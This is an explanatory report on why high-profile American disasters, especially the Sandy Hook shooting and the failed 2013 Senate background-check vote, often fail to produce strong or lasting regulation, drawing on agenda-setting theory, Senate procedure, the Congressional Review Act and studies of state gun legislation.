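# Disasters that drew wide attention but did not lead to strong regulation

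## How a disaster becomes law, and what counts as failure

Some disasters quickly lead to strong new laws, while others dominate the news for months and bring public demands for regulation but leave the law much as it was. Several of the best-known American disasters of this century either changed the law little or led to laws that later governments weakened. They include the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout, the 2012 mass shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The same is true of two personal data scandals, the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data. The 2026 security incidents involving AI systems may be the newest examples.

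Regulation after a disaster counts as decisive when it places binding duties on those who caused the harm, addresses the cause of that harm, and is still in force and being enforced years later. Disasters seldom lead to regulation that meets this standard, and political scientists have spent about forty years working out why.

### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's focusing events

The usual starting point is John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three "streams" that run through a political system more or less independently. Signé (2026) summarises them for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. In the problem stream, people in government come to see a condition as a problem they should address. In the policy stream, experts and analysts develop proposals. The politics stream consists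 of elections, interest groups and the public mood. New policy becomes possible when the three meet, during a short period Kingdon called a policy window. Advocates, lobbyists and analysts whom he called policy entrepreneurs try to bring the streams together, often with a proposal they already favour.

Kingdon was building on an older model of how organisations decide, published by Cohen, March and Olsen in 1972, in which people with a solution look for a problem to attach it to about as often as people with a problem look for a solution. The bill that follows a disaster may therefore well be one that somebody already wanted. That is useful, because there is rarely time to write a good law from scratch, but the bill may fit the disaster poorly, and opponents can point that out.

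A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. Statistics can show a problem getting worse for years without much happening, and Kingdon thought that problems usually need a push from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. He called such a push a focusing event. His definition was loose, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland tightened it in the 1990s so that researchers could count and compare cases. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, lists his criteria: the event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community; and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland speaks of a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a disaster will attract.

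Birkland's main finding is that focusing events, such as disasters, change agendas more reliably than they change policy. His study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most of these events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which worked to expand the issue and others to contain it. His book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) names several conditions for turning awareness into policy: media attention, an issue that matters to a large part of the public, advocacy groups already working on it, and policy ideas that existed before the disaster.

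School shootings are the standard example of events that draw attention but do not lead to laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on very divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem after such an event, partly to crowd out the other. The nature of the damage may matter too. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, contrasts the highly visible oil from the tanker Exxon Valdez with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had intangible effects, came during an already polarised debate and led to less concrete results.

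Reform also gets harder with time. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarm rises fast and then fades as people begin to see what the solutions would cost. Birkland accepts much of this but thinks some events lead to lasting change. A single event may not be enough, however. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy windows opened only after experience of similar events had accumulated.

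### Four steps from a disaster to a lasting rule

Kingdon's theory was mostly about how an issue reaches the agenda, and critics objected that it did not explain why so many issues get there and go no further. Signé describes a 2015 model by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that addresses this gap by separating an "agenda window", which produces a proposal, from a "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether it is adopted. Dividing the process further, into four steps, makes disasters easier to compare.

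1. The disaster gets attention, from the public and from Congress or an agency. Every famous disaster passes this step, more or less by definition.
2. Somebody writes a bill. This is harder than it looks, because a legal text has to take a position on what caused the harm. Signé cites a 2024 study by Øvald in which the agenda window yields only commitments to act, with the bargaining over content still to come.
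3. Congress enacts a binding duty. Passing some law is not sufficient. DeLeo and colleagues count eleven federal laws that responded to COVID-19 between March and August 2020, among them a $2 trillion relief package, and find that none of them changed existing policies or institutions so as to prevent another pandemic.
4. The duty survives. An agency writes the detailed rules and enforces them, and later Congresses, presidents and courts leave them standing.

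The American cases reached different stages. The background-check bill that followed Sandy Hook reached the Senate floor and failed there. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main response to the 2008 crisis, became law, and the dispute then shifted to whether its rules would last. No general federal privacy law followed Equifax or Cambridge Analytica. The remedies for these cases differ and can conflict. For example, a lower voting threshold in the Senate would help a bill stuck on the floor, but it would also make it easier for the next majority to repeal whatever had passed.

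### How American law gets made and unmade

A bill normally goes first to a committee, a panel of members of one chamber who specialise in a subject. The chair largely controls whether the committee holds hearings or a vote, and most bills never leave committee. A bill that does must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form and then go to the president. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

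The House works by simple majority, but the Senate mostly does not. The Congressional Research Service's 2017 guide, *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, explains that the Senate has no motion by which a simple majority can end debate and proceed to pass a bill. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means delaying a vote indefinitely. Senators can end a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. Sixteen senators file a motion, and the Senate usually votes on it on the second day it meets after that. If 60 of the 100 senators agree, consideration of the bill can last at most 30 more hours. Opponents can force this process twice on most bills, first over whether to take up the bill and then over the bill itself.

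A count of failed cloture votes would understate the effect of the Senate's 60-vote rule, probably by a lot. The Congressional Research Service notes that the majority leader may decline to call up a bill that faces a filibuster, and that a bill's supporters may accept changes they dislike to avoid one.

One party rarely holds 60 seats. Republicans had 53 in July 2026, when President Trump was pressing them to abolish the filibuster (Phillips, 2026, *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, refused. *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster* (Cole) reports that the former vice president Mike Pence defended the rule as a "cooling saucer" that forces the parties to find consensus. The rule may not last. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said on 1 December 2026 that his caucus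 would soon discuss it, according to an openly partisan RedState article, *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026). The article also relays a prediction by Bill Shipley, a former federal prosecutor, that Democrats will keep the filibuster because Trump could veto whatever a simple majority passed.

Many statutes set a goal and leave an agency to fill in the details through rulemaking, which often takes a long time. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone, and issues a final version, which opponents can usually challenge in court. The White House budget office also checks that rules agree with the president's priorities, according to *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. An industry that lost in Congress therefore gets several more chances to narrow what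 it has to do, at a time when the public has mostly stopped paying attention.

A president who cannot get a bill through Congress can issue an executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch that needs no vote. The order can tell agencies to use powers that statutes already give them, but it generally cannot create new legal duties for private companies by itself, and the next president can cancel it with another order.

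Agency rules are harder to undo than executive orders, but Congress can still overturn them under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then has 60 days, counted in a special way, to strike it down by a fast-track procedure. This takes a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, so the Senate does not need 60 votes (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Congress Reviewed*, 2025). The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new statute allows it. The act also bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*.

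In the two decades before 2017, Congress used this power successfully only once, in 2001, against a workplace ergonomics rule. GAO's list of overturned rules, which runs to April 2026, has 43 entries, 22 of them from 2025. Ballotpedia (2025), a reference site on American politics, noted that this was more than in all other years combined. A rule that may have taken 60 senators and years of agency work to create can be removed by a bare majority with a willing president.

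The time limit on this power is also less firm than it looks. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, so California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency under the Clean Air Act to set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency under President Biden granted three such waivers, one in 2023 and two in January 2025, and did not send them to Congress because it did not regard them as rules. The Trump administration then sent them. GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that the Congressional Review Act did not cover the waivers, but Congress overturned all three in June 2025, when the first was more than two years old.

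After a disaster, a strong federal law can raise protection in every state at once, but a weak one can preempt, or override, stricter state laws. An industry that expects state regulation therefore has a reason to support a mild federal bill. Companies also have a fair argument for a single standard, since fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow and may add little safety.

### Disasters that did produce strong law, and the selection problem

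The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to significant changes in aviation security worldwide. Both responses were substantive, and a report that covered only Sandy Hook and Deepwater Horizon would miss them.

Cases chosen because regulation failed cannot be used to estimate how often it fails, and they are weak evidence about why. Even if a well-organised industry fought new rules in every case, that would not be enough to explain the failures, because the oil industry was also well organised in 1989 and Congress acted anyway.

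A proper estimate would start from every event in some field that met Birkland's definition, including those that nobody now remembers, and count how many led to binding rules that lasted. Birkland's books do part of this by comparing whole classes of event (oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes, hurricanes, attacks on aviation) and including successes. According to the encyclopedia entry *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, the concept of a focusing event remains underdeveloped and few researchers study how these events work. Memory may also be biased, because a disaster that led to an effective rule tends not to recur, and people forget that there was ever a problem.

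Failed cases are better evidence on the narrower question of at which step a particular proposal stopped and who was able to stop it. Congress keeps good records of both.

### Why decisive does not mean good

"Decisive" describes how strong a rule is and how long it lasts. A binding, durable rule can still address the wrong cause or cost more than it saves, and a bill that fails in the Senate may have been a bad one. The legal scholar Roberta Romano has argued in general against writing financial laws in a crisis. A scholar who generally wants governments to learn from disasters offers an example from another field, September 11.

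After the September 11 attacks, political pressure overcame the Bush administration's initial reluctance, and the government created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. In a 2009 article, *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that little about the attacks called for this reorganization. Emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, given the scale of the event. The failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration controls, yet the FBI and the CIA, which were better placed to prevent an attack, stayed outside the new department. FEMA lost its preparedness work, and attention moved from natural hazards to terrorism. Birkland concludes that this change in emphasis significantly weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters.

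It is harder to say how much this contributed to the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Birkland grants that the storm might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s. He also says the agency's decline began before September 11, with the Bush administration's cancellation of a program that helped communities limit damage in advance. In 2006, after Katrina, Congress reversed part of the reorganisation by giving FEMA back its preparedness functions.

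## Sandy Hook and the Senate vote on background checks

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children aged six and seven and six members of staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. President Barack Obama called that day for "meaningful action", regardless of the politics. In April 2013 the Senate voted on the main proposal, an amendment to extend background checks to more gun sales. A majority of senators voted for it, and polls put public support for wider checks at about 90 percent, but it failed. Gun control is the usual American example of a small group of voters defeating a much larger one, and researchers have measured in some detail how this happens.

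### What the amendment would have done

Federal law already required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check buyers against a national database of people who may not own guns, such as convicted felons. A buyer who failed a check at a dealer's table at a gun show could then buy from a private seller in the parking lot. The bill before the Senate would have required checks on most private transfers too. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, said this would include a father's gift of a gun to his child.

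Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wrote a narrower replacement for that provision. Manchin was a lifetime member of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights organisation, and had its top rating. He and Toomey negotiated for weeks over a text meant to attract Republicans in the Senate and eventually the House, according to CBS News' *Background checks voted down; Senate gun bill in peril*. Their amendment covered sales at gun shows and online but exempted in-person private sales, as The Washington Times (2013) reported.

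The amendment also offered gun owners several things they wanted, which Collins and Manchin described in the debate (Congressional Record, 2013). A state permit to carry a concealed weapon could replace a background check. Private sellers would be protected from lawsuits if a buyer passed a check and later used the gun in a crime. Veterans whom the government had listed as mentally unfit to buy guns would get a better right of appeal. Any official who tried to turn sales records into a national gun registry would face up to 15 years in prison. The amendment would also have pressed states to send missing criminal and mental-health records to the background-check database.

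The background check amendment did not restrict any type of weapon. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, offered a separate amendment to ban future sales of 157 models of semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Her proposal was more relevant to the attack, since the Sandy Hook gunman had carried ten 30-round magazines and fired at least 154 rounds in under five minutes. But it had far less support in the Senate, where it got 40 votes.

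### The vote

The Senate voted 54 to 46 for the amendment on 17 April 2013, short of the 60 votes it needed. The roll call published by ProPublica shows 48 Democrats, four Republicans and two independents in favour, and 41 Republicans and five Democrats against. The Republicans who voted for it were Toomey, Collins, John McCain of Arizona and Mark Kirk of Illinois. AlterNet (2013), a left-wing site, lists four Democrats who opposed it: Heidi Heitkamp of North Dakota, Mark Pryor of Arkansas, Max Baucus of Montana and Mark Begich of Alaska.

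The fifth Democratic "no" came from the majority leader, Harry Reid, who supported the amendment but switched his vote at the last minute to keep the right to bring it up for another vote. Counting him, 55 senators supported it, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013).

The leaders of the two parties had agreed in advance that the amendment would need 60 votes, according to The Washington Informer (2013), so this was not formally a cloture vote. Such agreements are common because they protect opponents as a filibuster would, without the days of delay. The 60-vote threshold also blocked proposals that gun owners liked. A Republican alternative that concentrated on enforcement and missing records got 52 votes, and a proposal by John Cornyn of Texas to make states honour each other's concealed-carry permits got 57. Under simple majority rule, the Senate would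 have expanded background checks and loosened concealed-carry rules that afternoon.

The four Democrats who opposed the amendment took much of the blame, but if they and Reid had voted yes, the total would have been 59, one short of the 60 needed. Supporters still needed at least one more Republican, and the bill would then have gone to a Republican-controlled House.

### How a small group outvotes a large one

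After the vote, Obama asked how something could have 90 percent support and still not happen. He answered that opponents of gun control stay focused on the issue at election time and supporters do not. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) developed that answer into a formal model. It starts from the observation that guns are a secondary issue for most people. In Gallup surveys from 2017, fewer than 2 percent of respondents called gun control the country's most important problem. A voter can favour background checks and still choose a senator based on taxes or health care.

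To illustrate the effect on a senator, suppose a state has a million voters, of whom 900,000 favour wider background checks and 100,000 oppose them. Of the opponents, 20 percent will vote against any senator who supports the checks, whatever else the senator has done. Only 1 percent of the supporters will likewise vote against any senator who opposes the checks.

- A yes vote costs the senator 20,000 votes (20 percent of 100,000).
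- A no vote costs 9,000 votes (1 percent of 900,000).

Each voter who moves to the other candidate changes the margin by two votes. A senator who expected to win by 30,000 votes would therefore lose by 10,000 after voting yes and win by 12,000 after voting no. A senator who wants to stay in office votes no, even if they agree with the 900,000.

The result depends on the size of both groups and on how strongly they feel. If 3 percent of supporters voted on the issue alone, a senator would lose 27,000 votes by voting no, more than by voting yes. The two losses are equal at about 2.2 percent. A senator expecting to win by 200,000 could ignore the calculation and vote as they liked. If opponents were only 2 percent of the state, a senator would lose 4,000 votes by voting yes and could safely support the checks. If they were 40 percent, the loss would be 80,000, and hardly any senator there would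 risk it at any point in a term. The calculation therefore changes votes mainly in competitive seats, in states where the intense minority is neither tiny nor very large.

Organisation makes the threat credible. Voters rarely follow Senate amendments, so somebody has to tell gun owners how their senator voted and remind the senator that gun owners will find out. The NRA, which had about four million members in 2012, did both through ratings, magazines and alerts. Its money seems to have mattered less than people often assume. Bouton and colleagues report that lobbying spending on gun regulation was about 2 percent of that on finance or on health.

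An organisation that members trust can also shape what they think a bill contains. In the debate, Manchin quoted an NRA alert claiming that his amendment would "criminalize the private transfer of firearms by honest citizens". He called this a lie because the amendment exempted relatives, friends and neighbours. The alert was more accurate about the provision the amendment would have replaced. Manchin also reminded senators that in 1999 the NRA's executive vice president, Wayne LaPierre, had told Congress that background checks at gun shows were reasonable.

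The Senate's structure gives extra weight to states with many gun owners. Every state has two senators regardless of population, and 41 senators can block a bill. The 21 smallest states, which elect 42 senators, held about 11 percent of the population at the 2010 census. The opposition in 2013 extended well beyond these states and included senators from Texas and Florida, but the four Democrats who joined it came from states that together held under 2 percent of Americans. PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) described the winning side as Senate Republicans backed by rural-state Democrats.

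### Measuring the intense minority

Bouton and colleagues tested their model on 1,460 individual votes that senators cast on guns between 1994 and 2012. Senators serve staggered six-year terms, so on any vote some are close to an election and others are not. If single-issue voters matter, Democrats, whose party mostly favours gun control, should become more likely to vote pro-gun as their election approaches. Republicans should not change, because they already vote that way.

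The data fit this fairly well. Democrats in the last two years of a term were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to cast a pro-gun vote than Democrats with longer to go. Comparing each senator's votes with their own votes at other times gave a difference of about 10 points. Republicans showed no significant change. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, cast eleven votes on gun bills in the sample. His one pro-gun vote came in 2008, and it was the only one of the eleven held shortly before he was up for reelection.

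The researchers found no such shift among Democrats who were retiring or held safe seats. It appeared only in states with a middling number of gun enthusiasts, which they estimated from subscriptions to gun magazines. These tests are weaker than the main result because they cover far fewer senators, and the estimates for safe seats are too imprecise to rule out an effect of ordinary size.

Two comparisons make the explanation more convincing. On the environment, the intense minority is on the other side, and it was Republicans who became about 2 points more likely to vote for environmental protection near an election. On abortion, both sides have committed single-issue voters, and elections made no difference to how senators of either party voted. A general tendency for senators to drift towards the centre before elections would not easily produce that pattern.

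Still, a shift of 7 to 10 points among Democrats cannot explain most of the 2013 result. The parties had already moved far apart on guns, and 41 Republicans voted no for reasons that had little to do with the date of their next election. Election timing only partly fits the votes of the four Democratic opponents. Pryor, Begich and Baucus held seats that were up in 2014, but Heitkamp had just won a six-year term. Two other Democrats from conservative states, Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Kay Hagan of North Carolina, were also up in 2014 and voted yes. Both lost that year, as did Pryor and Begich, so voting no evidently did not guarantee reelection.

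In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss describes a "missing movement" for gun control. Bouton and colleagues draw on her work for the point that gun-control groups had far fewer members than gun-rights groups, and less committed ones. To study why gun owners are so easy to mobilise, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe compared decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine with letters to newspapers about gun control. He argues that the NRA helped turn gun ownership into a social identity that members feel they must defend. On this account, the NRA partly built the intensity in the example above over many years, and gun-control groups might in principle build something similar.

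A shocking event might have the same effect faster. In the worked example, raising the share of committed supporters from 1 to 3 percent would reverse the senator's choice. Baxter-King (2024), in *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity*, looked for such a change using nearly 500,000 interviews from weekly surveys between July 2019 and January 2021, a period that included ten mass shootings. He compared people near a shooting with similar people elsewhere, and tracked national opinion in the days before and after. To measure intensity, he had respondents choose between packages of policies, which shows how much weight they give each policy.

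The shootings had no appreciable effect on which gun policies people preferred, either nearby or nationally, and usually none on how important they considered the issue. The exception was a pair of shootings with many victims on adjacent days, after which people across the country ranked gun policy as somewhat more important. Among earlier studies, which used smaller surveys, some find modest increases in support for gun control near a shooting, and others find that Democrats and Republicans grew further apart in their views. None of the ten shootings in Baxter-King's data was an attack on young children at school, so Sandy Hook may have had a larger effect. Legislators seem to respond as little as voters do. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, find that state legislators do not, on average, change how they vote on guns after a shooting in their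 own district.

The majority may also be smaller than it looks. People answering a pollster have heard no counter-arguments, and the question is usually about checks in general rather than a particular bill. In 2016 ballots on background checks for private sales, Maine narrowly rejected them and Nevada narrowly approved them. Bouton and colleagues warn that ballots can be misleading too, because single-issue voters are more likely to turn out and the wording can affect the result. Real support was probably well below 90 percent, but given the large polling lead, it would be surprising if most Americans had opposed the amendment.

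### The reasons opponents gave

Parts of the opponents' case were strong. Feinstein and Manchin both conceded that the amendment would not have prevented Sandy Hook. The gunman's mother had bought the weapons legally, and he had no criminal or psychiatric record that a check would have found. Kingdon's theory would predict this poor fit, since advocates had attached an existing proposal to a new disaster. Manchin replied that the Newtown parents knew this and hoped the law might save somebody else's child. That is a reasonable argument for expanded checks, but it means the case for them had to rest on ordinary gun crime, which gets much less attention than school shootings.

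Other senators objected on constitutional grounds. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, said the amendment fell short of his commitment to the right to keep and bear arms (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker Opposes Expanded Background Checks*, 2013). The Supreme Court had ruled in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) that the Second Amendment protects an individual right, but not an unlimited one. The courts might well have upheld the background check amendment, but a senator may think a law infringes a right even when a court would allow it.

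Cornyn and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued that Congress should repair the existing system before expanding it. Cornyn said that a court had found the 2007 Virginia Tech gunman mentally ill but that the record never reached the federal database. Graham said that the database also lacked the names of some 14,000 people whom courts in his state had judged a danger to themselves or others. He also said that about 80,000 people had failed a check the previous year and that the government had prosecuted 44 of them.

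The point about records was a good one, and the amendment tried to deal with it, so the real disagreement was over whether to expand checks at the same time. The prosecution figure is less persuasive because a failed check stops a sale whether or not a prosecution follows. A buyer turned away by a dealer could still go to an unlicensed seller, and the amendment addressed that gap.

Some gun owners also feared that wider checks would lead to a national registry. The amendment prohibited one, but that might not reassure people who distrusted the government, because a later Congress could lift the prohibition.

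### The 2022 law and where it stands

Congress did pass a gun law nine years later. On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and on 24 May another killed nineteen children and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. Cornyn negotiated the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and two other senators. The NRA opposed it, but the Senate passed it by 65 votes to 33 on 23 June, with fifteen Republicans in favour, and President Biden signed it two days later.

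Its main provisions were modest:

- Checks on buyers under 21 now include a search of juvenile and mental-health records, and the FBI can delay a sale for up to ten business days to complete it.
- A conviction for violence against a dating partner can now bar a person from owning guns, as it already did for spouses. In many cases the bar ends after five years.
- Gun trafficking, and buying a gun on behalf of someone else who may not have one, became specific federal crimes.
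- A broader definition of who is in the business of selling guns brought more sellers under the licensing and background-check rules.
- States received money for crisis programs, including laws that let a court temporarily remove guns from a dangerous person. Much larger sums went to mental health and schools.

The act did not require background checks on all sales at gun shows or online, so on this central point it was weaker than the amendment that failed in 2013. It also did not ban assault weapons or raise the minimum age for buying them. The Uvalde gunman was 18 and had bought his rifles legally, so the act's extra record search for young buyers was relevant to the attack, but it would have stopped him only if it had found a disqualifying record.

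Several things may explain why this bill passed. It put almost no new duties on ordinary gun owners, and it included the better records and greater attention to mental health that Cornyn and Graham had asked for in 2013. Both men voted for it. Two shootings had happened ten days apart, which resembles the one situation in which Baxter-King found that voters cared more. The electoral calendar also helped. Of the fifteen Republican senators in favour, four were retiring and only two were up for re-election that November, which is roughly what the model of single-issue voters would predict. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, but the modest content probably mattered most, because Republicans had many earlier chances to support stronger bills after shootings and nearly always declined.

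The act's gun provisions were still law in 2026, and repealing them would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. But in April 2025 the Department of Education moved to end about $1 billion in school mental-health grants that the act had funded, and a group of states sued. Congress had provided much of the remaining grant money in yearly instalments, the last of them for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. The duty to contact state and local authorities about buyers under 21 expires on 30 September 2032 unless Congress renews it, so opponents will not need 60 votes to end it.

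## State gun laws after mass shootings

State legislatures write much of American gun law, and most can pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60-vote threshold that stopped the federal bill after Sandy Hook. They become more active on gun policy after a mass shooting, but in the period researchers have studied most closely, the clearest result was that Republican legislatures made guns easier to buy and carry.

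### Comparing states with and without a shooting

The main evidence comes from Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019). They searched a legal database for gun bills introduced in the fifty states between 1990 and 2014 and found 20,409, of which 3,199 became law. They compared these bills and laws with 169 public mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, counting only shootings that killed at least four people and were unrelated to gangs, other crime or a domestic dispute. According to their slides on the study, these shootings caused 940 deaths, about 0.1 percent of all gun deaths in the period.

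A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because gun bills rise and fall nationally for other reasons. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in states that had a shooting with the change over the same period in states that did not. If a state goes from 20 gun bills to 25 while the others go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of the shooting is about 14 percent (25 divided by 22), not 25 percent. Their model has the form

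expected number of bills = exp(state effect + year effect + β × shooting in the previous year + controls)

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as California always introducing more gun bills than Wyoming. The year effect accounts for changes that affected all states at once. The controls include party control and unemployment. For bills introduced, β was about 0.14, or roughly 15 percent more bills in the year after a shooting. That is two to three more bills in an average state.

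The design assumes that, without the shootings, the affected states would have followed the same trend as the others. This is plausible because nobody can predict where a public mass shooting will happen. The researchers checked 32 state characteristics, and only unemployment predicted shootings. They also randomly assigned imaginary shootings to states 1,000 times, and the model produced false effects no more often than expected by chance.

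Two paralegals read a summary of each enacted law and judged whether it tightened or loosened gun restrictions. They agreed that 872 laws tightened restrictions and 312 loosened them, together about 37 percent of the total. They disagreed on most of the rest. When they agreed on a direction, they were right at least 90 percent of the time, based on a set of bills the researchers had read in full.

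### What the legislatures did

The table shows how legislation changed in the year after a shooting, depending on which party controlled the legislature. Luca and colleagues state some of these percentages, and the rest follow from their coefficients. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| | Republican | Democratic | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | +48%* | +11% | about 0 |
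| Laws enacted | +32%* | +7% | −11% |
| Laws loosening restrictions | +115%* | −27% | +8% |
| Laws tightening restrictions | about 0 | about 0 | −24% |

The number of loosening laws more than doubled after a mass shooting in states with Republican legislatures. This held when the researchers left out each state in turn, so no single state produced the result. But the estimate rests on few laws, since the average state passed one loosening law every four years. About 150 of the 1,250 state-years in the data followed a shooting, and if shootings fell evenly across states, Republicans controlled the legislature in around 50 of them. The effect may therefore amount to about fifteen additional laws in 25 years. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a third more loosening laws to almost four times as many.

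Although the effect on tightening laws was not statistically significant, the data cannot rule out that Democrats tightened gun laws after shootings nearly as often as Republicans loosened them. Under Democratic legislatures, the confidence interval runs from about 24 percent fewer tightening laws to 33 percent more. States passed about 0.7 tightening laws a year on average, so 33 percent more would be roughly one extra law for every four shootings. The Republican effect on loosening laws is about the same size when counted in laws instead of percentages. These figures rely on averages for all states, and the true starting points probably differ by party.

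The deadliest shootings may have a different effect. After shootings that killed ten or more people, the number of laws tightening gun control increased significantly under both parties. This result is based on only 11 state-years, so it is weak evidence at best.

Other limits come from the design:

- It measures only what a state did beyond the national trend. Gun bills rose sharply across the country in 2013, probably because of Sandy Hook, and the year effect removes that rise. Poliquin and colleagues acknowledge that they may understate the influence of shootings for this reason.
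- It counts laws without weighing them, so a ban on a type of weapon counts the same as a small change in permit fees.
- It stops in 2014.

Gun-control groups have grown much stronger since 2014. The Sandy Hook shooting led to the founding of Everytown for Gun Safety, which former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg backed. The group spent more than $15 million on state races in 2020, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*. The same article cites a count by the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organisation, of 179 new gun-control measures in more than a dozen states since the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida. In 2020, states passed 42 laws that tightened restrictions and 14 that loosened them. These counts have no comparison group, so they do not show that shootings caused the change, but they make it risky to assume that the pattern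 of 1990 to 2014 still holds.

### Legislators' votes and the public's attention

A legislature could pass more gun laws after a shooting because its members changed their minds, or because its leaders brought up bills that members already supported. Chen and Kappelman found evidence for the second explanation. They took some 15,000 state gun bills from 2011 to 2022, which the Giffords Law Center had graded as strengthening or weakening gun control, and used roll-call votes to score each of 14,585 legislators yearly. They then compared 90 legislators who had a mass shooting in their district with legislators who never had one.

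The estimated shift was close to zero. The confidence interval excludes a shift of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, so this null result is much more informative than the one for tightening laws. Neither party shifted, and the result was the same for school shootings and for shootings with nine or more deaths. Districts also did not later elect people with different views on guns.

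John McKinney, the Republican leader in Connecticut's Senate, represented Newtown. After the Sandy Hook shooting he helped to pass a state gun law then regarded as the nation's toughest, and his score moved a long way towards gun control. Chen and Kappelman found that shifts as large as his were about as common among legislators with no shooting in their district. Sandy Hook may still have affected McKinney, who told his caucus he would work with the Democrats, but a change like his is weak evidence of how shootings affect legislators in general.

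In interviews with the researchers, five California legislators described the pressures on them. One Republican recalled party leaders warning that every tweet about gun control would cost $1 million in extra spending to defend the seat. The researchers could not confirm this. Their method would also probably hide most of any shift that a whole legislature made together, because they rescaled each state's scores every year against a general measure of legislators' ideology.

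The public responds to mass shootings that get heavy news coverage. *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2023) examined 44 public shootings between 2011 and 2021 and tested whether engagement jumped on the day of each. After the ten with the most news coverage, Google searches for "gun control" rose by about 2.2 standard deviations and searches for "gun rights" by about 1.9. Tweets about both also rose. Shootings with little coverage had almost no effect on searches or tweets.

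Pressure on politicians, however, rose only on the gun-control side, through petition signatures and donations to political action committees. This may still fit the picture of a committed minority facing an indifferent majority, because a surge in donations in the week of a shooting is not the same as a vote on the issue two years later. Earlier research that Reny and colleagues cite finds no effect of shootings on turnout or on which party people vote for. The one-sided result also partly reflects the data they could get. The three gun-control petitions they studied all began in response to shootings and gathered over 750,000 signatures, while the two gun-rights petitions had about 42,000.

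Nobody has measured well how long public interest lasts after a mass shooting. Reny and colleagues' method detects the jump in interest but not the decline, and they say only that the rise in searches lasted long after the Parkland shooting. As a rough guide, Luca and colleagues found that evening news about guns roughly quadrupled after a shooting and stayed above its earlier level for at least a week. Most legislatures cannot act that fast because they have to wait for their next session.

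### Two ready remedies

Mass shootings can lead to opposite laws because gun-control and gun-rights advocates each have their own account of what went wrong and a remedy they already favoured. Gun-control advocates say the gunman got a weapon too easily, so the state should check buyers more carefully, make them wait or raise the minimum age. Gun-rights advocates say nobody at the scene could shoot back, so the state should let more people carry guns.

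Texas expanded a program that trains school staff to carry weapons in the year after a 2018 shooting killed ten people at Santa Fe High School. Florida passed a law in 2019 allowing teachers to be armed, and one of its Republican supporters, Chuck Brannan, said, "It allows the good guys to stop the bad." People who favour gun control often see such laws as a perverse response to a massacre. Supporters of the laws think they address the cause of the deaths, and can point out that an armed guard might have helped at Newtown, where a background check would not have. Counting laws does not show whether armed teachers make schools safer.

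After a mass shooting, the party that governs a state determines which remedy becomes law. One party controlled both chambers in about three-quarters of the state-years that Luca and colleagues studied. Split legislatures, the closest state equivalent to a divided Congress, showed no significant change on any measure.

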